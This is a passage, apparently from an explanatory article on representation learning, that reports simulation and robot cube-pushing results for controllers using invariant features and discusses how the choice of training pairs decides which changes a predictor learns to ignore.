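In a simulation that met the theorem's assumptions closely, the measured leak into the invariant block was 0.003 with correct pairs and 0.33 without them. In a robot cube-pushing task, a controller that read only the invariant features succeeded in 99.3% of trials under normal conditions and 99.7% under changed lighting, but in only 71.5% when the camera moved. A controller based on R3M, an existing pretrained encoder, dropped further when the camera moved, from 97.7% to 48.0%. Under the theorem's conditions, moving the camera would have made no difference, but the matched robot recordings shared their content only approximately, and the new camera positions may have been outside the range covered in training.

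The choice of pairs also determines which changes the predictor will ignore. Hua and colleagues give the example of camera movement, which is irrelevant for recognising an object but essential for estimating the viewpoint. A traffic sign classifier trained on pairs that differ in colour would learn to ignore colour, and so would confuse signs that differ only in colour.
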